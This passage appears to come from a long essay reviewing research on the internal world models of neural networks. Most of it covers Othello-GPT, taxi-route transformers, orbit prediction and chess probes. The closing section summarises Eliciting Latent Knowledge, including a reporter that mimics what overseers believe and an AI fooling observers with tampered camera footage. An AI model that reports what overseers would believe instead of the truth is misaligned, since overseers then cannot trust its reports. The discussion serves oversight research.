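- The network solves the task.

The last assumption requires the algorithm and the network to give the same answers on ordinary inputs. This limits "any" to algorithms that solve the same task as the network, but the theorem still matches the network to all of them, including those that work in completely different ways.

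The burglar alarm, which should sound only if it is armed and the door is open, shows how the proof works. One algorithm stores whether the alarm is armed and then checks the door. Another stores whether the two conditions match (both true or both false) and then checks the door. Both are correct for all four inputs, and we can build a map that makes either one fit:

1. Give each input a number, such as 2 for "unarmed, door open" and 3 for "armed, door closed". Let the map turn each input's activations into two coordinates that both equal its number. These two inputs become (2, 2) and (3, 3).
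2. Use the first coordinate for the stored variable. A 3 there tells us the input, so we can look up the variable's value in a table. For input 3, "armed" is true and "match" is false.
3. Copy the first coordinate from the run on input 3 into the run on input 2. The result is (3, 2), which no real input produces, so we can choose which activations it maps back to.
4. To fit the first algorithm, choose activations that make the alarm sound. To fit the second, choose activations that keep it silent.

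If we do this for every possible swap, both algorithms score 100 percent on the same network. The table we wrote contains the algorithm, and the network only has to be able to produce each output. Sutter and colleagues extend the construction to many layers and infinitely many inputs. It still works because there are more real numbers than inputs, so the map always has enough codes and unused activations.

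A map like this could be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps made from invertible neural networks. On the task with two pairs of objects that Geiger and colleagues used, their most complex map reached over 80 percent interchange accuracy on a network with random weights.

The next experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm stores the order in which the names appear and uses it to pick the right one. With a flexible map, this algorithm matched randomly initialised Pythia models perfectly, even though these models can't do the task and so don't satisfy the theorem's last assumption.

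### What linear maps buy, and what they assume

A rotation has to transform all the activations in the same way, so it can't send each swapped state wherever the researcher likes. A high score therefore depends more on the network itself. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's ability. An eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect throughout training, including before the model had learned anything.

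Using only linear maps assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which is that networks encode variables in linear subspaces, such as directions or planes in the space of activations. There is evidence that this isn't always true. Sutter and colleagues cite work on recurrent networks that store sequences nonlinearly, and on syntactic structure that nonlinear probes recover better than linear ones. When a linear map fails to find a variable, the variable might therefore be absent, or it might be stored nonlinearly.

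The choice of map also affects claims about where a variable is. On the matching task, linear maps scored much lower in the third layer than in the first two, which suggested that the relevant variables were easy to find only in the first two layers. The difference vanished with nonlinear maps. Sutter and colleagues call the choice a dilemma because simple maps may miss real structure, flexible ones can produce structure that isn't there, and there is no agreed way to balance these risks.

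Linear maps aren't completely reliable either. Their scores sometimes exceeded the network's own accuracy on the task, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves. Geiger and colleagues had seen a similar problem in very wide untrained networks.

With any map, researchers can run the same control on an untrained network and also test the map on items that weren't used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map for the Pythia models on one set of names and tested it on another, the score was low. A map that captures how the model stores the order of the names should work for Alice and Omar as well as for Juana and Kristi.

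### One network, many explanations

Simple maps don't guarantee a unique answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network learned XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether the first input is 1 and the second isn't, or the second is 1 and the first isn't. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 algorithms for XOR using formulas up to three steps deep.

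The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations in two ways. First, they searched for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed. They found 85, and the neurons in each could be read as logic gates in about 536 different ways on average. Second, they started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

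As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, because neurons used for more tasks are open to fewer alternative readings. The number stopped falling at about four gates.

XOR is an extreme case because it has only four inputs, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may behave differently. But they found the same problem in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the smallest circuit isn't a convincing solution, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a circuit that implements a completely different algorithm.

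Some of these explanations may not compete. A circuit is sufficient if it can produce the answers alone, but the full network might rely on another circuit, or on both. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that require researchers to justify the parts an explanation leaves out. For example, we could disable a proposed circuit in the full network and see whether the network still gives the same answers.

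Othello-GPT may be a real case of two mechanisms in one network. From about the middle of the game, it often computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg suggest that when few squares are empty, the network can use a shortcut that doesn't need the whole board. But editing the network's internal board still works late in the game, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. The shortcut and the board could therefore both be correct explanations of the late game.

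### When two explanations are the same

The number of rival explanations depends on when two of them count as different. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Its method compares models without first identifying either interpretation.

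To compare models A and B, researchers can make a variant of A by changing components that don't affect how it does the task. They then check whether the variant's activations are more similar to A's or to B's, allowing for linear transformations. They do the same starting from B, and repeat this many times. If A and B work in the same way, a variant of A should be as likely to resemble B as A. The resulting score, called congruity, is near 1 if the variants are equally likely to resemble either model more, and near 0 if each variant always more closely resembles the model it was made from.

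Sun and Toneva tested this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six solutions by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 versions of each. All the networks were at least 96 percent accurate, so their answers could hardly distinguish them. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting methods but only 0.01 between sorting and counting methods.

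They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families but only 0.13 between them.

This is good evidence that networks with the same answers can differ in measurable ways. It doesn't show what their states represent, because two networks could share an interpretation that nobody has described correctly. The comparison also depends on linear similarity and, for the language models, on earlier work identifying which components matter. Sun and Toneva treat equivalence as relative to a chosen level of abstraction, which seems right for Othello-GPT. "Black or white" and "mine or yours" are equivalent if we only ask which discs are where, but not if we ask what a later layer can recover with a weighted sum.

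### Three kinds of rival

Suppose two readings of a representation both survive the edits. The next step depends on where they disagree.

Two rival readings may differ only in coding, like labelling Othello discs by colour or by whether they belong to the player about to move. Researchers can then limit the decoder, ideally before they see any scores, and test which code it can recover. The code matters for interventions, since a fixed "black" vector would push a disc towards the wrong owner on half the turns. It matters much less for accuracy, because translating correctly between the codes leaves the same mistakes on the board.

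Other rival readings match on every training input but differ elsewhere. If malignant moles and rulers always appeared together in the training photographs, for example, a representation of one could be mistaken for a representation of the other. Similarly, a direction that seems to encode the year may also respond to ordinary numbers, and a state that seems to track the truth may instead track what a human would believe. Limiting the decoder won't help if both quantities are equally easy to read. Researchers have to build inputs for which the readings predict different results, such as a photograph of a harmless mole next to a ruler.

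In Othello, a forced pass can separate two readings of the same representation. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg used whether the move number was odd or even to decide which colour of disc was "mine" and which was "yours". The network could be tracking which player is about to move, or only whether the number of moves so far is odd or even. The two readings agree until a player has no legal move and must pass. A pass adds no token to the move list, so afterwards they give opposite labels to every disc. If the training games contained no passes, only a new game with one could separate the two readings.

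Such tests rule out only the rival readings that someone has thought of. They also show which quantity a state tracks, but not which one it is supposed to track.

Finally, some rival readings always lead to the same predictions. If we turn an Othello board through 180 degrees, the starting position looks the same, so every legal game has a rotated twin that is also legal. Square C5 becomes F4, for example. We could read the activations for C5 as being about F4 if we also rotated every other square and the name of every move. No list of moves could show that this reading was wrong, and every edit to the activations would work as before. The usual reading's only advantage is that it matches how people label the squares.

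### Does permanent disagreement matter?

One response is that rival readings are harmless. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict and control a system, even if others would do equally well. They compare this with physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics use different terms but make identical predictions. The rotated board supports this view, because the network makes exactly the same number of errors if we rotate the ground truth along with the reading.

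The opposite response is that permanent rivals undermine talk of content altogether. Suppose we read an activation as "E6 holds one of the current player's discs". A sceptic could read it as "this list of moves is one of those after which the rules would put the current player's disc on E6". The first reading is about a board and the second is about text, but both are true of exactly the same lists. If nothing selects between them, we can't answer the interesting question, which is whether Othello-GPT represents a board or only a complicated property of its input.

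The sceptic has a point, but accepting it concedes less than it seems to. Specifying the lists in the reading about lists takes the rules of Othello and all 64 squares, so that reading keeps the whole structure of the board. It attributes much more structure to the network than the claim that the network has only learned which moves tend to follow which. The readings about lists and boards also give the same error rate, so we can measure accuracy without choosing between them.

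The inputs a system accepts also affect whether two readings ever diverge. Othello-GPT accepts only lists of moves. If a larger system also accepted photographs of boards, we could show it a position without a list and check whether the same activations responded and guided its moves in the same way. If they did, the reading about lists would no longer cover every case. So we may have to accept indeterminacy for Othello-GPT, but not for every network.

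Indeterminacy is a serious problem for a test of accuracy when the rival readings differ on what counts as an error. If a language model repeats a popular misconception about a city, that is an error if its target is the city, but not if its target is people's beliefs about the city. When the training history doesn't determine which target is correct, a tester can still report two scores, one against an atlas and one against a survey of what people believe.

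## Measuring how accurate a world model is

We know the streets of Manhattan, the rules of chess and Newton's law of gravitation exactly, so nobody disputes the ground truth when researchers test a network's model of them. Even then, the same network can score almost perfectly on one measure of accuracy and close to zero on another.

### Same corner, different routes

The simplest test is whether a model's next move is legal, but a model can do well on this test with no information about the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a variant of Connect Four. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and any column with space left is a legal move. On a board 1,000 rows high, a model that always gives each column a probability of one in seven predicts a legal move in more than 99 percent of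 positions.

This model passes because different boards usually allow the same next moves, and their legal moves differ only many moves later. Vafa and colleagues therefore compare whole sequences of further moves, called continuations. Their method works for any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Myhill and Nerode proved in the 1950s that in the smallest description of such a world, any two different states have at least one continuation that is legal from one and illegal from the other.

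A model "accepts" a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 1 percent. There are three scores:

- Compression precision uses two sequences that lead to the same state. The model should accept the same continuations after both. A pair scores zero if the researchers find a continuation that the model accepts after one sequence and rejects after the other.
- Distinction recall uses two sequences that lead to different states. The researchers list the shortest continuations that are legal after only the first. Recall is the share of these that the model accepts after the first sequence and rejects after the second.
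- Distinction precision starts from the continuations that the model itself accepts after only the first sequence. It is the share of these that really are legal after only the first.

The Connect Four model accepts everything everywhere, so its distinction recall is zero.

Vafa and colleagues tried this on a real map. They took the start and end points of New York taxi rides and turned each ride into a list of compass directions through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers to predict the next direction, using three training sets: the shortest routes, the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths (to imitate traffic), and random walks. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 percent of new trips.

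| Measure | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear probe finds the current intersection | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

The first two rows suggest that all three networks have an excellent map, but the other three rows suggest that the first two networks have a poor one. They also suggest that even the third network often treats two routes to the same place as if they led to different places. Its compression precision was 1.00 when the researchers looked only one turn ahead, but 0.50 when they checked full continuations.

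The low distinction recall of the first two networks may partly reflect their training data. Recall penalises a network for rejecting any legal continuation, but a network trained only on shortest routes could have a perfect map and still give a legal turn in the wrong direction a probability below 1 percent, because its training data contains no such turns. Training data is a less plausible explanation for low compression precision, because when two routes reach the same corner on the way to the same destination, the best way to finish the trip is the same for both.

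A change that improves one score can lower another. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that, for a network trained on shortest routes, training it to predict several tokens at once raised compression precision but slightly lowered distinction precision.

### Drawing the map and adding detours

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the directions. They kept every intersection in its true position and generated routes for 6,400 random pairs of start and end points. Whenever a route was impossible on the real map, their algorithm added the one false street that let the route continue for as long as possible. Even with this lenient method, the map for the random-walk network contained streets that left an intersection in one direction and ended up in another, and many that would have had to pass over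 other streets.

A few random mistakes could also distort the map. To check this, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's own errors. The resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's errors weren't just random. However, the random pairs differed from the trips the networks had trained on, and about 20 percent of the random-walk network's routes between them were invalid, compared with less than 5 percent on ordinary test trips.

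The detour test shows whether these faults matter in practice. At each step, the researchers replaced the network's turn, with a fixed probability, with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. (The paper describes replacing turns, although Quanta Magazine says the researchers blocked streets.) The table gives the share of routes that were valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
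|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The drop to 0.69 is worse than it looks, because a single detour was apparently enough to make the network fail most trips that included one. The average training sequence of shortest routes is about 40 tokens long, so with a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn, only about a third of trips would include any detour, and about a third of trips failed.

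The random-walk network handled detours well despite a compression precision of only 0.50. So in this experiment, telling different places apart mattered more for rerouting than recognising the same place. The network had also seen far more unusual routes in training, which probably explains both its high distinction scores and its success with detours.

Othello shows a similar contrast. The two original Othello-GPT networks, one trained on championship games and the other on random legal games, did about equally well on the next-move test. But the championship network's compression precision was 0.00, while the random-game network scored 0.98 and did almost perfectly on both distinction measures. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1 percent of moves with random legal ones, only 66 percent of the championship network's games stayed legal. The random-game network kept at least 97 percent of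 its games legal at every replacement rate they tried.

The method can also work with prompts alone. Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when it had a full set of clues. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and its compression precision was 0.21. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this score is weak evidence about current models. Outside researchers can, however, repeat the test on any model they can prompt.

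### Learning something new from a few examples

All these tests score a network on its original task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that a good world model should also help a network learn new tasks. Many rules can fit a small dataset, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some of them over others. A network that has learned the map of a city should favour rules that depend on where a route ends, regardless of the path taken.

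Their inductive bias probe tests for this in five steps:

1. Choose a world model to test for, which assigns a state $\phi(x)$ to each input $x$.
2. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and make a small dataset $D$ of labelled inputs.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on $D$ to get a predictor $\hat m_D$.
4. Use $\hat m_D$ to label new inputs.
5. Repeat with new random labels. For Othello, Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples each.

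The dataset may not contain a particular state, so there is often no correct label for a new input. The probe therefore scores consistency. The first formula measures how well the network respects state, meaning how often it gives the same label to two inputs in the same state:

$$\text{R-IB} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\hat m_D(X_i) = \hat m_D(X_j)\} \,\big|\, \phi(X_i) = \phi(X_j)\big].$$

The second measures how well it distinguishes states, meaning how often it gives different labels to two inputs in different states:

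$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\hat m_D(X_i) = \hat m_D(X_j)\} \,\big|\, \phi(X_i) \neq \phi(X_j)\big].$$

Suppose routes A and B end at the same corner and route C ends at another. We fine-tune four copies of a network on four sets of random labels, and they label the routes like this:

| Copy | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
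| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Routes A and B get the same label from three of the four copies, so R-IB is 0.75. Route C matches A three times and B twice, which is five matches out of eight, so D-IB is 1 − 0.625 = 0.375.

These raw scores are hard to interpret. The labels are random, so even a perfect network would give two different corners the same label half the time, and its D-IB would be about 0.5. A network that labelled every route by tossing a coin would have an R-IB of 0.5. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. One way to do this is to double D-IB, and to subtract 0.5 from R-IB before doubling it. Our toy network would then get 0.5 for respecting states and 0.75 for distinguishing them. (An appendix to the paper reverses the endpoints but also describes larger values as better, which agrees with the main results.)

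On this scale, a network that gives every input the same label scores 1 for respecting states and 0 for distinguishing them, while the coin-tosser scores 0 and 1, so either score alone isn't very informative.

### Othello under the new test

Vafa and colleagues compared a transformer that had learned to predict legal Othello moves with an untrained one of the same design.

| Transformer | Respects states | Distinguishes states |
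|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained on Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Untrained | 0.708 | 0.843 |

Pre-training on 20 million games did not help the network treat games with the same board alike, and it made the network worse at distinguishing different boards. These results are surprising because the similar network in the earlier study had near-perfect compression and distinction scores. They are also hard to reconcile with the experiments in which researchers changed Othello-GPT's moves by editing its internal board.

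The same paper contains evidence that pre-training does teach the network about the board. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned both transformers to predict which colour has more discs. The pre-trained one was right 95.6 percent of the time, and the one without pre-training 75.4 percent. Pre-training also helped with two other questions about the balance of discs, and it helped all five kinds of network the researchers tried.

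These results may differ because the tasks make different demands. A network that represents each disc can easily learn to count them. With only 100 random labels to learn from, the same network may learn some other difference between the games, because a random label doesn't indicate that the whole board matters. The inputs also came from a narrow sample of 210 ten-move openings, all of which used the same moves in different orders so that a network couldn't identify a board just by checking which moves had occurred. So the low scores show that the network doesn't base new rules on the board by default, though it may still represent the board.

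Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks instead group boards by which moves are legal next. Boards with the same legal moves aren't training-equivalent, since they can lead to different legal moves later, but they call for the same immediate prediction. The pre-trained transformer scored 0.458 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the incorrect boards often had exactly the same legal moves as the true board.

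Pairs of different boards scored 0.458 when they had the same legal moves and 0.625 when they had different ones, which is good evidence that legal moves matter. But this gap explains little of the low overall score. The score for all pairs was 0.624, so pairs with the same legal moves must have been rare in the sample. Most of the network's failures to distinguish boards therefore came from pairs with different legal moves, where the correct predictions differ.

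### Orbits without gravity

The best-known result in the paper concerns planets. Kepler described their orbits as ellipses with the Sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where they would be. Newton later explained the ellipses with a force, which depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

Newton's law of gravitation applies to problems unrelated to predicting orbits. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns this general law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, about 20 billion tokens.

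The network's predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. A high $R^2$ is easy to get here because planets move little between observations, but the network's squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that the planet would stay where it was.

This experiment used a version of the probe for continuous quantities. The labels were simple functions of the planets' relative positions, velocities and masses, which are all the information required by Newtonian mechanics. The experiment compared the fine-tuned network with an "oracle" that received this information directly. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

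They then fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the gravitational force and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, all wrong. In one formula the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and in another to $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$. Three of the five formulas did not include distance. When they ran the same search on the oracle's predictions, they got Newton's law all five times.

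The oracle shows that the search method works, but not that the network contains five laws. Symbolic regression returns a formula even when the predictions follow no simple rule, and small changes in the sample could then produce a very different one. The safest conclusion is that the network didn't use Newton's law to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues go a little further, saying that it behaves as if it has a collection of rules of thumb, each for a different task.

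### Kepler's model and Newton's model

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. At the start of training, neighbouring bins had nothing in common, so the network had to learn from examples that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly. A linear readout of position from its token vectors had an $R^2$ of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurry clouds. Such a poor map of space makes it hard to work out a force that depends on distance.

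They made three changes to fix this:

1. They gave the network continuous coordinates instead of bins, so it no longer had to learn which positions are close together.
2. They added random noise to the past positions during training. With continuous coordinates, small errors otherwise build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Vafa and colleagues had tried continuous coordinates and found that they worked worse than bins, and Liu and colleagues think the missing noise may explain this.
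3. They limited how many past positions the network could use.

The third change matters because Newtonian mechanics doesn't need a long history. If $\vec r_i$ is the planet's position at step $i$ and $\Delta t$ is a short time step, then approximately

$$\vec r_{i+1} = 2\vec r_i - \vec r_{i-1} - \Delta t^2\, GM \frac{\vec r_i}{|\vec r_i|^3}.$$

The first two terms repeat the last movement, and the third adds the pull of the sun. We need only the last two positions.

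When the network could use only two positions, linear probes recovered the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999, but recovered the shape of the ellipse with only about 0.9. With a window of 100 positions, the probes recovered the ellipse with about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian network seems to fit an ellipse to the whole history and continue the curve.

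The Keplerian network also predicted more accurately. A long history averages out noise, while an error in either position makes a calculation from only two less accurate.

Which network has the right world model depends on the target. Both make good predictions about planets on undisturbed orbits, but the Keplerian network is better if the target is the planet's future position on such an orbit, and the Newtonian network is better if the target is the force. The training data does not favour either target, because every training orbit was an ellipse that obeyed Newton's law. Value equivalence raised the same issue for planning, where a model with false details can still be right about everything the planner needs.

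The two models should make different predictions if something disturbs the orbit, such as a collision that knocks the planet off course. Two observations after the collision, the Newtonian network has enough information to predict the new orbit. The Keplerian network still has 98 positions from the old orbit in its window, and may fit a single ellipse to positions from both orbits. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian model will perform better in situations unlike the training data.

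Even the Newtonian network has probably not learned Newton's law in full. Liu and colleagues simulated a single planet and gave the sun the same mass in every orbit. The network may have learned how the force depends on distance, but it could not have learned from this data how the force depends on mass, so it would have no basis for predicting a stronger pull if the sun's mass doubled.

The evidence for both models is also limited because it comes from linear probes, without interventions to test whether the networks use what the probes find. And the Keplerian network is not the one that Vafa and colleagues tested, so we don't know whether theirs had also learned ellipses or only a set of rules of thumb. They could help settle this by running their inductive bias probe again with the shape of the ellipse and the planet's place on it as the state.

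### Searching for the worst case

The compression and distinction scores depend on the 1 percent threshold for accepting a continuation. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) criticises this threshold as arbitrary and looks only at the move a model chooses. A model is sound if this move is legal after every legal sequence, so a single illegal move shows that it isn't sound.

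One study tested 24 small chess networks by having an adversary play white against each one. On each turn, the adversary tries every legal move and plays the one after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. The adversary wins if the network makes an illegal move.

None of the networks was sound. Those with large training sets made legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 percent of the time on ordinary test games. But the adversary forced an illegal move in at least 97 percent of its games against the four networks trained on ten million random games.

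Part of this difference comes from counting games instead of moves. If 0.2 percent of a network's moves are illegal, it will make at least one illegal move in about 14 percent of games in which it moves 75 times. The rest comes from the adversary's choice of positions. Against one of these four networks, an opponent that chose legal moves at random won 67 percent of games, while the adversary won 97 percent.

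A network trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess did much better when games started from familiar openings, with the adversary winning only about 39 percent. But the adversary won 67 percent of games when each side first made ten random moves, and 86 percent when each side made thirty. Human players rarely reach such positions, so the network had seen few of them. This suggests that the network appeared to know the rules partly because good moves kept it in familiar positions.

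Many of the networks also became unreliable as soon as a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. The rules of chess don't change after move 150, so a network that worked out its moves only from the board should not get worse at that point.

Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that the board found by linear probes has little effect on the network's moves. In the networks with large training sets, an attack designed to confuse the probe sometimes produced illegal moves, but between 81 and 98 percent of those moves were also illegal on the board the probe decoded. In those cases, the probe was still right about the relevant part of the board when the network made an illegal move.

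That conclusion may be too broad. The probes read the last layer, where a network has little processing left to do. Edits to Othello-GPT's deepest layers also failed to change its moves, but edits that started in earlier layers worked well. The chess networks might use a representation of the board in their middle layers and keep an unused copy in the last layer.

Adversarial sequences are good at exposing gaps, but the adversary's success rate doesn't show how often a network fails in normal use. If one adversary finds no gaps, a better one still might. Soundness is also a limited standard, because a taxi model that drove round the same block forever would never make an illegal turn and so would count as sound.

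### Testing simulators that produce video

Many explicit world models now generate video in response to a user's controls, and the video can look right while the physics is wrong. *WMEval* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these systems by running the same actions in each model and in nine scenes built in Unity, a game engine, then comparing the results. Unity records the position, speed and momentum of every object, so the comparison can cover how objects move as well as how the video looks.

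In one scene, the user's action should make an object roll into something and topple it, setting off a cascade of dominoes. Google's Project Genie averaged 0.98 for producing movement in the right direction in this scene, where 1 is perfect agreement with Unity. But in the test of cause and effect, it completed the whole chain in only 3 of 15 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 48 percent, but the result was still significantly worse than that for Unity's own videos.

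Across the six systems, Hu and colleagues found that videos that looked plausible could still get physical quantities wrong, and that a system could do well on one kind of consistency but not another. For example, it could keep the main character's appearance stable while the lighting or the scene's layout changed.

The benchmark has to estimate physical quantities from the generated video because these systems give no direct access to the state of the scene. Other AI models track the objects and judge whether each event in a chain occurred. Hu and colleagues ran the same tools on Unity's videos to measure the tools' errors, which they consider small enough for their comparisons. Direct access to the scene's state is rare. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, examined 163 papers that built world models and found only six with a way to look up object states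 or physical parameters while the model was running.

This benchmark scores world models against Unity's physics, which isn't always the same as real physics. Some of the people behind the benchmark work for Unity. In one scene the user tilts a bottle of liquid, and Unity uses a stylised formula for the sloshing, so a world model that had learned how real water moves could lose points. For rolling balls and collisions, Unity is probably close enough to reality that the difference hardly matters.

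### What each measure can and cannot detect

| Measure | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of next moves that are legal | Frequent mistakes in ordinary situations | Confusion between states that allow the same next move |
| Compression precision | Failure to recognise that two sequences have reached the same state | Confusion between different states; the result depends on a probability threshold |
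| Distinction precision and recall | Confusion between states that differ only several moves later | Failure to recognise the same state; recall can also penalise a model for avoiding legal but bad moves |
| Reconstructed map | Errors that no single consistent map could explain | Whether the model uses any map internally |
| Detours | Errors that appear when a trip or game leaves familiar ground | Errors that don't affect the route or the legality of moves |
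| Inductive bias probe | Whether a model bases new rules on the chosen state | Knowledge that the model has but doesn't use when learning from a few random labels |
| Linear probes for forces or ellipses | Which quantities are easy to read from the activations | Whether the model uses them, and quantities that nobody thought to look for |
| Adversarial sequences | Rare illegal moves, with a concrete example of each | How often the model fails in normal use, and legal moves that it never chooses |
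| Comparison with a physics simulator | Wrong motion, momentum or causal order in realistic video | Errors in the simulator itself, and errors too small for the tracking tools to measure |

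## Aiming a model at what is true rather than at what people say

A tester can compare a model's map of Manhattan with the real streets. But many questions people want AI systems to answer have no such independent record, and the only labels come from people who may be wrong. A model trained on those labels could end up tracking the facts, what writers assert, or what an overseer (the person who checks its answers) would believe. These usually agree, so finding out which one a model tracks takes some effort.

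### Translating the model or simulating the human

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor receives the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. But the video may look good even if a thief has taken the diamond and left a convincing fake on the pedestal or put a picture in front of the camera.

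The predictor has to take the picture into account to predict correctly that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, so its internal state should contain information about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge. They consider training a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The simplest plan is to train the reporter on easy cases, where people can supply the right answers, and hope that it also answers truthfully in cases that people can't judge.

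Two very different reporters would do well in this training. The *direct translator* finds what the predictor's state contains about the diamond and puts it into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at every point in space, the translator finds the points that contain the diamond and checks whether they are inside the vault. The *human simulator* uses only the video and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. If people always label the training cases correctly, the two reporters give the same answers on those cases and can differ only on cases outside the training set.

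Mistakes in the labels favour the simulator over the translator. Suppose an overseer labels 1,000 cases and a thief fools her in 20 of them, while the predictor's state contains the right answer every time. The translator gives the right answer in all 1,000 cases, so it matches only 98 percent of her labels. The simulator reproduces her mistakes and matches 100 percent. If a more capable system later fools her in 300 cases out of 1,000, the simulator will still match every label while being wrong in those 300 cases.

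Christiano and colleagues suggest training an AI critic to point out how the overseer might be wrong, and counting an answer as an error only when the overseer is confident. If the critic makes her withhold judgement in 15 of the 20 cases, 985 labels remain and the translator matches 980 of them, or 99.5 percent. The simulator's advantage shrinks from 2 points to 0.5, so a preference for the translator on other grounds, such as simplicity, would have less to outweigh. Christiano and colleagues expect errors in the data to be easier to deal with than the tie between translator and simulator that remains when the labels are perfect.

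### Two remedies and the counterexamples to them

Christiano and colleagues reject a remedy if they can describe any plausible situation in which it would produce a bad reporter. This standard is deliberately severe. A counterexample shows that a remedy isn't guaranteed to work, but it doesn't show how often it would fail.

One remedy is to get labels from someone who knows what really happened. A person operates the vault by hand, tries to fool the people watching the video, and then labels the case. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a human could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, so they see nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer gets the case wrong, while the translator gets it right.

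However, a reporter could simulate a better observer who checks all 100 flaws, and it would then match the operator's labels as well as the translator does. If the AI system later exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows, this reporter will miss the tampering even though the predictor's state contains information about it. The remedy works only if the tricks that matter later resemble tricks that people can invent.

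Another remedy uses the order of the predictor's computations. The translator can answer once the predictor has located the diamond, while the simulator needs the predicted video, which comes last. Training could therefore penalise a reporter for using results the predictor computes late. It could also penalise the reporter for doing a lot of computation itself, since otherwise it could redo all the predictor's work from the same inputs.

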